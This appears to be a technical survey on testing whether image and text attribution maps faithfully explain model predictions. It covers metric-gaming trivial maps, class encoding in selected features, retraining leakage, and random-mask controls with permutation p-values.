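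The experiments used a vision transformer and ResNets on 2,000 ImageNet images, each divided into 196 patches, and kept each attribution method's top 49. LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and all of them beat a random selection. The differences were less clear for a language model. In one unstable case, LIME's patches preserved the prediction "loggerhead sea turtle", but adding three more patches changed it to "coral reef".

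A large radius can be misleading because sampling gives every allowed set the same probability, and most of those sets contain about half the unmarked patches. With 147 unmarked patches, a sample at radius 100 typically restores about 73 of them, so the rate gives little information about images with 100 patches restored. At radius 2, by contrast, 99% of the possible additions restore exactly two patches.

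Both kinds of guarantee concern the stability of the prediction, despite the phrase "stability guarantees for feature attributions", and the attribution map is never recomputed. Restored patches always have their original content, so the guarantees cover mixtures of black and the original context but no new context. They are a much stronger test of sufficiency than a single black fill, but only indirect evidence that the map is robust.

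### Noise is a separate problem

Much research uses "robustness" to mean that a map stays the same when small amounts of noise are added to the whole input. Replacing the context instead keeps the marked pixels and changes everything around them. A map that marks the cat but depends on the litter box can stay the same under noise, because the box is still in the image, and a map that changes under noise can still depend only on the cat.

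*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) reports that LIME, which relies on random sampling, gave visibly different maps in two runs on the same image. An attacker can also make changes to an image that are too small for people to notice and that leave the prediction the same but produce an unrelated map.

Their remedy is to compute maps for many noisy copies and test each pixel separately. If a pixel's median score were no higher than a threshold, each copy would exceed that threshold with probability at most 1/2. The chance of at least 9 out of 10 copies exceeding it would then be at most 11/1,024, or about 1%, so 9 high scores out of 10 are good evidence that the pixel matters. In a recursive test, repeated runs on the original image similarly show how much the map varies when the context hasn't changed.

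When an explanation changes after noise is added to the input, the change may come from the model rather than the attribution method. Context tests have the same problem. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to copies of an image, and the model misclassified about half of them. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. If the model's output has changed that much, there is little reason to expect the explanation to stay the same.

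*Output Similarity-based Robustness* compares an input's attribution map only with the maps of inputs that the model treats as similar. An input qualifies if it is close to the original and the logit of the predicted class differs by no more than a set amount. A small generative network, trained separately for each image, produces these inputs. Training takes 46 seconds to about 3 minutes, depending on the image's size. The score is the average distance between the original map and the maps of these inputs, so lower is better.

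Kiourti and colleagues trained a good and a bad model on each of three datasets to check whether the score evaluates the attribution method independently of the model. On CIFAR-10, the good model was 83.9% accurate and the bad one 56.9%. An older sensitivity measure ranked one attribution method, Integrated Gradients, last on the good model and fourth on the bad one. The new score ranked all the methods in the same order on both models.

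A constant ranking is weaker evidence than it appears. Their distance depends on the scale of the scores, so a method that produces small numbers could rank well on any model. They also allowed the logit to differ by up to 5, which can change the odds of the predicted class by a factor of almost 150 if the other logits stay fixed. Even an identical logit doesn't guarantee that the model used the same features, since it might recognise a cat from the head in one image and from the body in another. Still, checking the model's output before blaming the attribution method is a good idea, and it also works for changes of context.

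### Reading the two results together

After changing the context, the tester has two results, one for the prediction and one for the map. They can combine in four ways.

| | Map stays the same | Map changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction stays the same | Neither appears to depend on this context, or the method responds too little to the model | The method may depend on context that the model ignores, or the model may have reached the same answer differently |
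| Prediction changes | The marked features were not sufficient, or the map missed the model's use of the context | The model probably uses the context, and a faithful map should change too |

A good method can also produce the top-right case, even though that case looks like the clearest sign of a bad one. Suppose a model's score for "cat" is *head* + 2 × *head* × *box*, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the model predicts "cat" if the score is above 0.5. With both present, the score is 3, and removing the head would lower it by 3. Without the box, the score is 1, and removing the head would lower it by only 1. The model predicts "cat" with or without the box, but a method that scores features by the effect of removing them should reduce the head's score from 3 to 1.

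If the original map marked only the head, it wrongly omitted the box, because removing the box lowers the model's score by 2 points. The later change in the head's score was correct. If the model's score had depended on the head alone, the same change in the map would have been an error in the method. The predicted class is "cat" throughout, so the tester should record the model's raw score, which is the only way to distinguish these two situations.

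An explanation may still be partly right if the map stays the same when the prediction changes. Bersch and colleagues examined a vision transformer that misclassified objects on unfamiliar backgrounds. In some of these errors, many individual patches still indicated the correct object even though the network's final prediction was wrong. A map for the object's class could reasonably stay on the object, but a map for the newly predicted class should move, so the tester has to specify which class each map explains.

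If both the prediction and the map change, the change in the map is not evidence against the method, because the model may have responded to the context. A composite unlike the training data could also have disrupted both. The original map can still count against the method if it left out context that supported the prediction.

The surest way to separate the attribution method's effects from the model's is to use a model that has little reason to depend on context. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, and its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets with the same objects and different backgrounds. In the two examples they show, its maps also put more weight on the object than those of an ordinary network. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places six kinds of geometric shape on crowded scenes from *Where's Waldo?*, using the same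 range of backgrounds for every kind. The models were about 99% accurate on new backgrounds, so they almost certainly relied on the shapes. If changing the background alters a shape's map but not the model's raw scores, the attribution method is probably responsible.

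## Maps that pass the test without explaining the prediction

An attribution map that gives every pixel a score of 1 passes a recursive prediction test perfectly, even though it contains no information about the model. Multiplying the photograph by the map changes nothing, so the model makes the same prediction with the same confidence, and the attribution method produces the same map. A map can also pass while keeping very few pixels, if the choice of pixels encodes the class.

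### Keeping almost everything

To check the usual scores, Poppi and colleagues built Fake-CAM, a map that assigns 1 to every pixel except the top-left one, which gets 0, whatever the image or network. The single 0 keeps Coherency defined, because a correlation requires some variation in the map. The table compares Fake-CAM with real methods on VGG-16.

| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Increase in Confidence (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
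|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 | 53.52 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 | 81.66 |

Fake-CAM had the lowest Average Drop on all six networks in the study and the highest Increase in Confidence on four of them. Darkening one corner changes the confidence only slightly and raises it almost as often as it lowers it, and Increase in Confidence counts even the smallest rise.

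Deletion exposes Fake-CAM most clearly. Almost all the pixels in its map have the same value, so the order in which they are deleted doesn't depend on the model, and the class score falls slowly. Insertion is less reliable here, since Fake-CAM scored better than Grad-CAM on it.

ADCC is Poppi and colleagues' own remedy. It adds a penalty for size, called Complexity, which is the average score in the map. With every quantity written as a fraction,

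ADCC = 3 / [ 1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop) ].

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so one value near zero pulls it close to zero. Score-CAM gets 3/(1/0.938 + 1/0.797 + 1/0.739) = 0.817. Fake-CAM's Complexity is almost exactly 1, so its 1 − Complexity term and its ADCC are both close to zero.

### A grey map that defeats the size penalty

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues found an equally empty map that ADCC does not catch. HalfCAM gives every pixel a score of 0.5, apart from one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Its Complexity is 0.5, and its Coherency is 1 because the map never changes. If the model loses no confidence,

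ADCC = 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/1) = 3/4 = 0.75.

Grad-CAM's ADCC on ResNet-50 was also 0.75. The assumption of no drop is generous but not absurd, because halving a photograph's brightness leaves every outline in place. Even if confidence fell by 20%, HalfCAM would score 0.71. A uniform map of 0.25 would score 0.90 if the network's confidence still did not drop at a quarter of the brightness.

HalfCAM depends on a continuous mask. Thresholding the map at 0.4 sets almost every value to 1, which the size penalty detects, and thresholding it at 0.6 leaves an almost black image.

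Domeniconi and colleagues tested HalfCAM and two other trivial maps, one almost all ones and one of random scores, on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks. HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods. All three maps scored low on ROAD, which fills removed pixels by noisy linear imputation. In their version, ROAD removes 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and averages the difference in confidence between the two orders. If nearly all of a map's pixels are tied, both orders are arbitrary and do about equal damage, so the score is close to zero.

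ARCC, a proposed replacement for ADCC, uses the ROAD score in place of 1 − Average Drop. If HalfCAM's ROAD score were 0.02, its ARCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 50), or about 0.06.

ROAD alone isn't enough because it uses only the order of the pixels. In one experiment, raising every score in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8, which turns 0.1 into 0.75, made the whole map much brighter. ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

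To find out which metric to trust, they ran ten attribution methods on the four networks, using their synthetic images of shapes on *Where's Waldo?* scenes. They measured how well each map matched the true region of the shape (by cosine similarity) and checked how strongly each metric's scores correlated with that match. They then repeated the test on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts a tester can remove to see how much each one matters. ARCC had the highest correlation on the shapes, and ARCC and ROAD did about equally well on FunnyBirds. Average Drop, one of the most widely used metrics, had the lowest correlation on both datasets.

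The shape regions are a good but imperfect standard, because a network can rely on a shape without using every pixel of it. If a network recognises triangles by their corners, a correct map would highlight only the three corners and would match the full triangle poorly.

ARCC probably has its own flaw, because any map that ignores the image gets a Coherency of 1. A fixed bright spot in the middle of the frame, for example, would also have low Complexity, and since photographers tend to centre their subjects, removing the middle first would usually hurt the prediction more than removing it last. If the spot had a Complexity of 0.2 and a ROAD score of 0.3 (made-up values), its ARCC would be 0.54. Most of the real methods in the study scored lower than that on ImageNet, though the CAM methods among them used an early layer, which gives noisy maps.

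### Encoding the class in the choice of pixels

A size penalty does not prevent a map from passing the test with a single pixel. Suppose every photograph in a set of cats and dogs has the same grey wall behind the animal, so both top corners always have brightness 0.5. A *selector* network takes the whole photograph as input and keeps one pixel. A *predictor* network, trained together with the selector, receives only the filtered image and classifies the animal.

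| Photograph | Corners before filtering (left, right) | Pixel the selector keeps | Corners after filtering | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5, 0.5 | left corner | 0.5, 0 | cat |
| Dog | 0.5, 0.5 | right corner | 0, 0.5 | dog |

The predictor can be right every time just by learning that a lit left corner means "cat". If the selector also learns to keep a lone lit corner, the recursive explanation matches the original too. But the kept pixel is the same grey in both classes, so anyone who read the map as an explanation would conclude that the system recognises cats by a patch of wall. This is *encoding*, in which the pixel's position reveals the class and its content is irrelevant.

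*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) showed that published methods encode the class in their choice of features. L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together, reached 96.0% accuracy on images of handwritten digits while keeping one pixel out of 784, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole image. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues also proved that if the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training penalises each extra feature, then the best solution keeps at most one feature. One pixel is enough because the selector can use a different pixel for each of the ten digits, and the predictor can learn which pixel stands for which digit.

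EVAL-X, the separate network trained on images with each pixel masked at random, can detect selections that encode the class in the pattern of kept pixels. Because its training masks have no connection with the class, EVAL-X can't learn to infer the class from their pattern and can use only what the kept pixels contain. On L2X's single-pixel selections, its accuracy was 11.4%, about what guessing among ten digits would give. For INVASE, another jointly trained method, accuracy fell from 93.1% with its own predictor to 50.3% with EVAL-X. Accuracy also fell on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. L2X's selections gave 75.0% accuracy with its own predictor and 54.0% with EVAL-X, in a dataset split almost evenly between the two classes.

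The exact figure of 11.4% deserves some caution because images with only one pixel unmasked are off-distribution for EVAL-X too. Random masking keeps about 392 of 784 pixels, give or take a few dozen, so EVAL-X almost never saw such images in training. The diagnosis of encoding still holds, because no single pixel's brightness could identify ten digits with 96% accuracy.

### A definition of encoding

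Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the idea into a condition that a tester can check. An explanation encodes if the fact that the method selected certain features gives information about the label beyond what the values of those features give. In the example, the chance of a cat is 50% given that the left corner is grey, but rises to 100% given that the method also selected that corner.

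The code can be less obvious than a corner pixel. In one of their examples, an input has three random bits, *a*, *b* and *c*. With probability 0.9, the label equals *a* if *c* is 1 and *b* if *c* is 0. An explanation that shows only the relevant one of *a* and *b* looks sensible, but it leaves out *c*, which determines which bit is relevant. Given only that *a* is 1, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7, because *a* is irrelevant half of the time. Learning that the method chose to show *a* reveals that *c* is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9.

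The next table shows their scores applied to this example, assuming ideal networks. The EVAL-X score here is the average log-probability of the correct label, so values closer to zero are better. STRIPE-X, the detector Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. To get the penalty, they take the mutual information between the label and the fact of selection, given the selected values, and multiply it by a weight of 20.

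| The explanation shows | EVAL-X | Penalty | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* and the relevant bit | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| only the relevant bit (encoding) | −0.44 | 2.04 | −2.48 |
| always *a* | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| always *c* | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X gives its best score to an explanation that doesn't encode, which Puli and colleagues call *weak detection*. But it also ranks the encoding explanation above the last two, which don't encode. A *strong* detector ranks every encoding explanation below every non-encoding one, and they prove that STRIPE-X is a strong detector if the weight is large enough. They also prove that ROAR, which removes the marked features and retrains, is not even a weak detector. In this example, removing the relevant bit leaves nothing that predicts the label, so ROAR gives the encoding explanation the best possible score.

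The difference between weak and strong detection matters when an explanation has to be short. With room for only one feature, the first row is unavailable and EVAL-X ranks the encoding explanation highest. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to avoid encoding, trains its predictor on random masks. In their experiments it always selected the switch feature, but when Puli and colleagues limited it to one of four patches in an image task with a similar switch, it left out the switch on every image, producing encoding explanations.

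Ranking "always *c*" above the relevant bit is questionable, since *c* alone doesn't help predict the label. A reader might learn more from an informative explanation with a warning attached. Reporting the EVAL-X score and the penalty separately would provide that warning, and the tester would not have to choose a weight. The score and the penalty still depend on trained networks, whose errors can make a good explanation look like an encoding one, or an encoding one look good.

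Language models can encode in the same way when they explain themselves. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. The prompt told the model that its explanation should include every word it had used. On over 70% of the data, the explanation included the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

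### Informative words that the model may have ignored

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, passed the EVAL-X test with a method that makes almost no use of the model. They counted how often each word occurs in positive and negative film reviews. For a new review, they took the classifier's predicted label and highlighted the words most typical of that label. EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7% with ten highlighted words and 92.4% with 100, against the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews. They count a method as detected if accuracy falls by more than ten points, so both versions passed. Highlighting a single word gave 61.5%, which would have failed.

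Unlike the grey corner, a word like "superb" suggests a positive review, so EVAL-X correctly scores these words as informative. But it does not measure whether the classifier used them, and it does not detect that the method chose them using the classifier's prediction. In a review with as much praise as complaint, the method would highlight only the side that matched the prediction.

Part of the problem is that Jethani and colleagues train EVAL-X on the true labels, so its score reflects the data more than the model. Puli and colleagues point out that the labels can come from the model's own predictions instead, and a tester who wants to explain a model should use those. Even then, the score wouldn't prove that the model relied on the highlighted words, since several groups of words may predict its answer equally well.

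### Selecting features without leakage

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) distinguishes *label leakage*, in which the selection of features gives extra information about the label, from *feature leakage*, in which it gives extra information about the values of hidden features. Both are impossible exactly when the probability of selecting a set of features depends only on the values of the features in that set.

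In their example, the label is the sum of two independent bits.

| First bit | Second bit | The selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | the first bit, 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | the second bit, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | the second bit, 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

A predictor built for this selection scheme is always right, although the selector hides 62.5% of the bits. The choice of which bits to show leaks information about the hidden ones. For the input (1, 1), the selector shows the first bit and hides the second. If the second bit changes to 0, the selector shows that bit instead, so its choice depends on a bit it had hidden.

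This check is a form of the context replacement described in the previous section. In the corner example, replacing the cat with a dog while leaving the left corner unchanged would move the selected pixel to the right. A black fill might miss this, because the selector can learn to keep a corner that is the only lit part of the image. Comparing maps across replaced contexts is therefore a practical way to look for encoding, though a faithful map may also change if the model itself uses the context.

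Oosterhuis and colleagues tested existing methods on a problem with ten binary features, small enough that they could closely estimate the best accuracy possible without leakage. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all beat that limit, so all four leaked. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depends on all ten.

Their alternative, *sequential unmasking without reversion* (SUWR), prevents leakage by selecting features without access to the values of those it leaves out. It starts with every feature hidden and reveals one or more. It then uses only the revealed values to decide whether to stop or reveal more, and revealed features stay revealed. On images of clothing, it recognised a pair of trousers from two patches of nine pixels each.

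SUWR's guarantee comes with limitations. SUWR makes its first choice before seeing any of the image, using the same probabilities every time, and everything it reveals stays in the explanation. For example, one of its explanations for a bag consists of four patches, one of which is empty. In photographs, where a cat can be anywhere, SUWR might reveal a lot of background before finding the cat. SUWR also builds a new classifier, so it cannot be used to check a Grad-CAM map of an existing one.

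### What the shape of a mask gives away

Encoding doesn't require a selector that learned to cheat. Rong and colleagues showed that ordinary attribution maps can give away the class through their shape when a tester retrains a network on the filtered images. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask and *x*′ the image after filling. Then

I(*x*′; *C*) = I(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + I(*C*; *M*) − I(*C*; *M* | *x*′),

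where I is mutual information. The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third cancels the second to the extent that the filled image conceals the mask.

In their example task, the class is the side of the image that an object is on. A good map marks the object, and ROAR removes it. If both sides are equally common and the background is plain, the remaining pixels contain 0 bits of information about the class, but the mask contains 1 bit because the hole is where the object was. A flat fill leaves the hole visible, so the third term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A retrained network can then be right every time, so ROAR gives a perfect map the worst possible score. With a seamless fill, the third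 term is 1 bit and the total is 0, as it should be.

To measure the effect, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from one attribution method, it reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten classes, compared with 85% for full images.

Good maps can also produce this result. An accurate map of a horse is shaped like a horse, so its outline should reveal the class. The tester therefore can't tell how much of the retrained network's accuracy came from the pixels and how much from the outline. This leak makes good maps look worse in ROAR, but in keep-and-retrain it makes maps look better, even those whose marked pixels contain nothing useful.

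### How exposed each kind of test is

Jointly trained systems are the most vulnerable to this problem because the selector and predictor can learn a shared code. Retraining tests are the next most vulnerable. The attribution method is fixed before retraining starts, but the new network trains on thousands of filtered images and can learn any regularity in their masks.

A recursive test is much safer on an ordinary trained classifier, which never saw filtered images in training and so couldn't have learned to associate a lit corner with a class. But the classifier can still respond to an outline, so it might classify a cat-shaped patch of carpet on a black background as a cat. An attribution method that searches for any region that makes the classifier repeat its answer could also find one that had little to do with the original prediction.

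PiNets trained on their own filtered images fall in between. The same network computes the map and the prediction, and training rewards it for keeping both stable under filtering. In principle, it could detect a triangle from the whole image and then mark a bright patch of background, which would survive the filter and produce the same prediction again. Adding up the marked pixels to get the prediction doesn't prevent this, because the network computes the coefficients from the whole image.

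Keeping the model fixed also doesn't stop a developer from gaming the test. Hsia and colleagues wrapped a text classifier in a second network that detects whether the input is a full document, only the highlighted words or only the rest. For full documents, the wrapper returns the classifier's own output. For highlighted words alone, it outputs complete confidence in the label it infers. Keeping only a random 10% of the words in a film review lowered the original model's confidence by 0.06 on average but raised the wrapped model's by 0.12, although both performed equally well on full reviews.

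### Recent work on the remedies

Retraining controls for off-distribution inputs, which is why *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, calls ROAR and keep-and-retrain some of the more defensible tests. But retraining also lets a network learn the masks.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the highlighted pixels and retrains less. One variant starts from the explained model and adjusts only its last layer, using a sample of filtered images. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. Training less and leaving most of the network unchanged should make codes harder to learn, but the model could still learn them, because the last layer trains on filtered images and the frozen layers may well respond to the outline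 of a mask.

They also identify a different kind of leftover information in ROAR. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attribution scores first, so pixels with strongly negative scores stay in the image, and these can lie on the object itself. For example, a patch of fur may raise the class score for "cat" but raise the scores for other animals more, which lowers the probability of "cat". A retrained network can then recognise the cat from the remaining fur, so a map that may have been correct does worse on ROAR.

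ROAD doesn't retrain the network, so it can't learn a code. Kim and colleagues describe ROAD as a "leakage-aware" check, but it doesn't show whether the fixed network is responding to the kept pixels or to their outline.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, keep joint training but replace each hidden feature with a random draw from that feature's values in the data instead of zero, so no special number marks a gap. They tested this on synthetic data in which the sign of one feature determines which of the others matter. With a zero fill, a selector can hide the sign feature whenever it is positive, for example, and let the zero stand for "positive", so it would show the feature only half of the time. INVASE showed it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while Hide&Seek and REAL-X had a median of 100%.

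REAL-X's perfect score here is consistent with the two earlier studies that found that it leaks. This test lets the method select any number of features and checks for only one particular omission, so passing it is weaker evidence than staying below Oosterhuis and colleagues' accuracy limit.

Drawing each feature separately can also produce combinations that never occur in real data, such as a stray bright pixel in a smooth sky, and a predictor could learn to spot them. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge this but found no sign of it, even with highly correlated features. They argue that leakage would be impossible if the replacements were drawn to fit the remaining features.

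That argument covers codes that depend on seeing where the gaps are, but a selector can also choose features for their values. For example, images might contain hundreds of noise pixels, each randomly 0 or 1 and unrelated to the class. For a cat, the selector keeps the noise pixels that are 1, and for a dog it keeps those that are 0. The system then redraws the other noise pixels at random, which is the correct distribution for them. About 75% of the noise pixels in a cat image will now be 1, compared with 25% in a dog image, so a jointly trained predictor can separate the two almost perfectly without knowing which pixels were kept. EVAL-X would detect this code, because noise pixels don't help predict the class under random masks.

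## Adding controls and checking the metric itself

Running the same test on maps of equal size that have nothing to do with the model's reasoning gives a baseline for judging the score. If a classifier repeats its prediction for 85% of photographs after filtering, that result is good when the baseline is 20% but worthless when it is 84%.

### Choosing the maps to compare with

The simplest control keeps a random set of pixels with the same total area as the explanation. This exposes maps that pass only because they keep a lot of the image. But the random pixels are scattered, so if the heat map is compact, its compactness rather than its content may help or hurt its result in the comparison, as in the retraining tests.

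A fairer control shifts, flips or rotates the explanation's own mask. If a shifted mask wraps around at the image edges, it keeps its area and most of its shape. With a continuous map, the control also dims the image by a similar amount. The result can depend on which properties the control matches. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), which tests attention heads in vision-language models, reports a set of heads that beat all 20 random sets under one kind of matching but not under another.

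A centred blob is a harder control to beat, because photographers tend to put their subjects in the middle. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) crops the photograph to a box, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. The score is the logarithm of the share of the image kept, minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so lower is better. The whole image scored 1.366, the plain gradient 0.451 and the paper's method 0.318. A fixed box in the centre, which does not depend on the photograph or the model, scored 0.645. That is 69% of the way from the whole image's score to that of the paper's method.

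A map borrowed from another image has the attribution method's usual size, smoothness and centre bias, but no information about the photograph being tested. Research on human gaze uses the same idea. People tend to look at the middle of a picture, so a model that always predicts the middle does well on ordinary scores. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) describes a corrected score that compares where people looked in one image with where they looked in others. A model that predicts only the centre gets 0.5, the same as chance. However, the correction also gives less credit for correct predictions at the centre, and borrowed maps have the same drawback. If the cat is nearly always in the middle, the borrowed maps will cover it too, and a good explanation will barely beat them.

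Borrowed maps can also test whether the mask's outline reveals the class. If the tester applies the map from a cat photograph to a photograph of a carpet and the classifier predicts "cat", the shape of the mask probably caused the prediction.

The tester should also run the model on the fill alone to see which class it predicts. Picard and colleagues found that networks confidently predicted some class for most fills, even when the image contained nothing else.

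*Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) proposes replacing many random maps with one control, the explanation's own ranking of the features in reverse. The method subtracts the reversed ranking's score from the original's, and a difference near zero suggests that the order hardly matters. This takes only one extra evaluation, but it gives no distribution of random scores. The control can also differ in shape from the explanation, because the reverse of a compact patch is a picture with a hole in it.

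Another control changes the model instead of the map. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method that searches for masks that preserve a model's output. To test the method, the paper replaces every parameter of the model with a random number and recomputes the masks. Over 100 photographs, the correlation between the old and new masks was 0.278, and the overlap between their marked areas was about 4% of their combined area. If the masks had stayed the same, they could not have depended on anything the model had learned. Passing this check is a minimum requirement, because it compares the trained model only with one that has random parameters.

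### A randomisation test

Suppose the model's confidence in its original class is 0.80 on the filtered photograph. The tester makes 99 random masks of the same area and similar shape, and 6 of them give a confidence of 0.80 or more. The p-value is

p = (6 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.07.

If the explanation were another random mask, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it would rank seventh or better 7% of the time. The formula adds one to both numbers because the explanation is one of the 100.

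Leaving out the ones makes little difference here, giving 6/99, or about 0.06, but it would give exactly zero if no random mask did as well. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that such zeros are most dangerous when researchers run many tests. With 1,000 photographs, the standard Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.00005 for any one of them. A p-value of zero always meets that threshold, even though 99 random masks cannot support a p-value below 0.01. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula with the added ones is exact, including that no random draw repeats another or the original.

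The number of masks also limits precision. A proportion of six out of 99 has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so a second batch could easily contain three or nine such masks. When a result is this close to 0.05, more masks are needed before drawing a conclusion.

The test should compare confidence or margins instead of the predicted class, which produces too many ties. If 60 of the 99 random masks also keep the predicted class, the p-value is 0.61 however good the explanation is.

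To test a whole dataset, the tester can draw one random mask for every photograph, calculate the agreement rate, and repeat this 99 times. If the real maps reach 85% and no random round does, p = 0.01. With thousands of photographs, even a tiny advantage will give a low p-value, so the size of the advantage matters more. A low p-value also shows only that the maps beat this kind of random mask, and they can do that while still missing much of what the model used.

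### Win rates for seven language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, made random controls the basis of a benchmark for language models. They keep the 20% of tokens (words or pieces of words) that an attribution method ranks highest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (score on kept tokens − score on empty input) / (score on full text − score on empty input).

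In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 79%. If that is higher than the retention for 46 of 50 random sets of the same number of tokens, the explanation's win rate is 92%.

They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using 500 examples per dataset, and on sentiment in six other languages. One attribution method ranked tokens by the model's attention weights and the other by gradients. The two main fills were deletion, which closes up the text around the kept tokens, and *retrieval infill*, which fills the gaps with text from other examples after filtering out words that would indicate the label. The table shows some of the win rates for attention.

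| Model and task | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, same task | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2, French reviews | 15.8% | 23.9% |

The 95% interval for the first deletion result is 82.1% to 90.7%, so random variation in the choice of examples can't explain the 44-point drop. But that gap is an outlier, since the median gap across 21 comparisons on shorter texts was 1.7 points and the mean was 4.6. Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on these texts, but on long film reviews infill gave the higher rate for four of the seven models.

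Basu and Chakraborty argue that the random sets cancel the effect of unnatural input because they go through the same fill as the explanation. The large gaps suggest that the cancellation is incomplete or that the fills measure different things. Deletion tests whether the kept words are enough on their own, and infill tests whether they outweigh other text that may carry its own sentiment. In either case, it is sensible to report both, as the paper recommends.

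Of the 56 English results with deletion, 18 had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those used gradients. In one case, Llama 3.1's gradients ranked "a" above "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive", and the explanation scored worse than every random set. Without a random control, this would have looked like an ordinary low score. However, half of the 18 were within five points of 50%, and the paper's intervals for other results extend about two to six points either way. It is therefore fair to call some of these explanations worse than random, but many may have been no different from random.

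The choice of 20% also affects which method scores higher. For GPT-2 on German text, gradients scored higher than attention when 10% of tokens remained (54.5% against 47.2%) but lower when half remained (42.0% against 66.6%). Win rates also had almost no correlation with how well explanations matched words that people had highlighted (an absolute value below 0.04 for all three models tested), which is more evidence that plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness. The main drawback is computation, since 50 random sets require about 50 times as many model runs.

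### Two pitfalls in breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows what a random baseline adds to a table of image results. The researchers used 1,022 scans of single breasts, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and held back 116 for testing. They applied seven attribution methods to a vision transformer's predictions. Their main test deleted patches in steps of 5% and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. They removed patches in four ways: painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the scan's minimum intensity, or blocking the network's attention to them.

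| Map | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With a black fill, removing random patches hurt the model about as much as removing the patches that any method marked. Without that random baseline, the methods' scores would look respectable. The researchers attribute the result to black patches being unlike anything in training, and they prefer blocking attention, which separated the methods from random much better. They describe both black and white fills as giving near-random results, but their figures support this only for black. With white, Grad-CAM was clearly better than random.

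The other pitfall is comparing maps that explain different things. Grad-CAM makes a map for one class, while raw attention gives the same map for every class. For a fair comparison, the researchers averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind last-layer attention at 0.407, so targeting a specific class had given Grad-CAM much of its advantage.

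They recommend comparing class-specific methods only with one another, blocking attention in transformers, and running numerical tests before clinicians interpret the maps. They also warn against judging a map by whether it falls on the lesion. The study covers one network, which was right on only 57% of the test scans. Some rank changes were also small. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swapped places when only the first 30% of removals counted, but their confidence intervals overlapped.

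### Testing a metric where the answer is known

Random controls test only whether a map scores better than chance. To check whether the metric ranks good maps above bad ones, the tester needs a model whose relevant features are already known.

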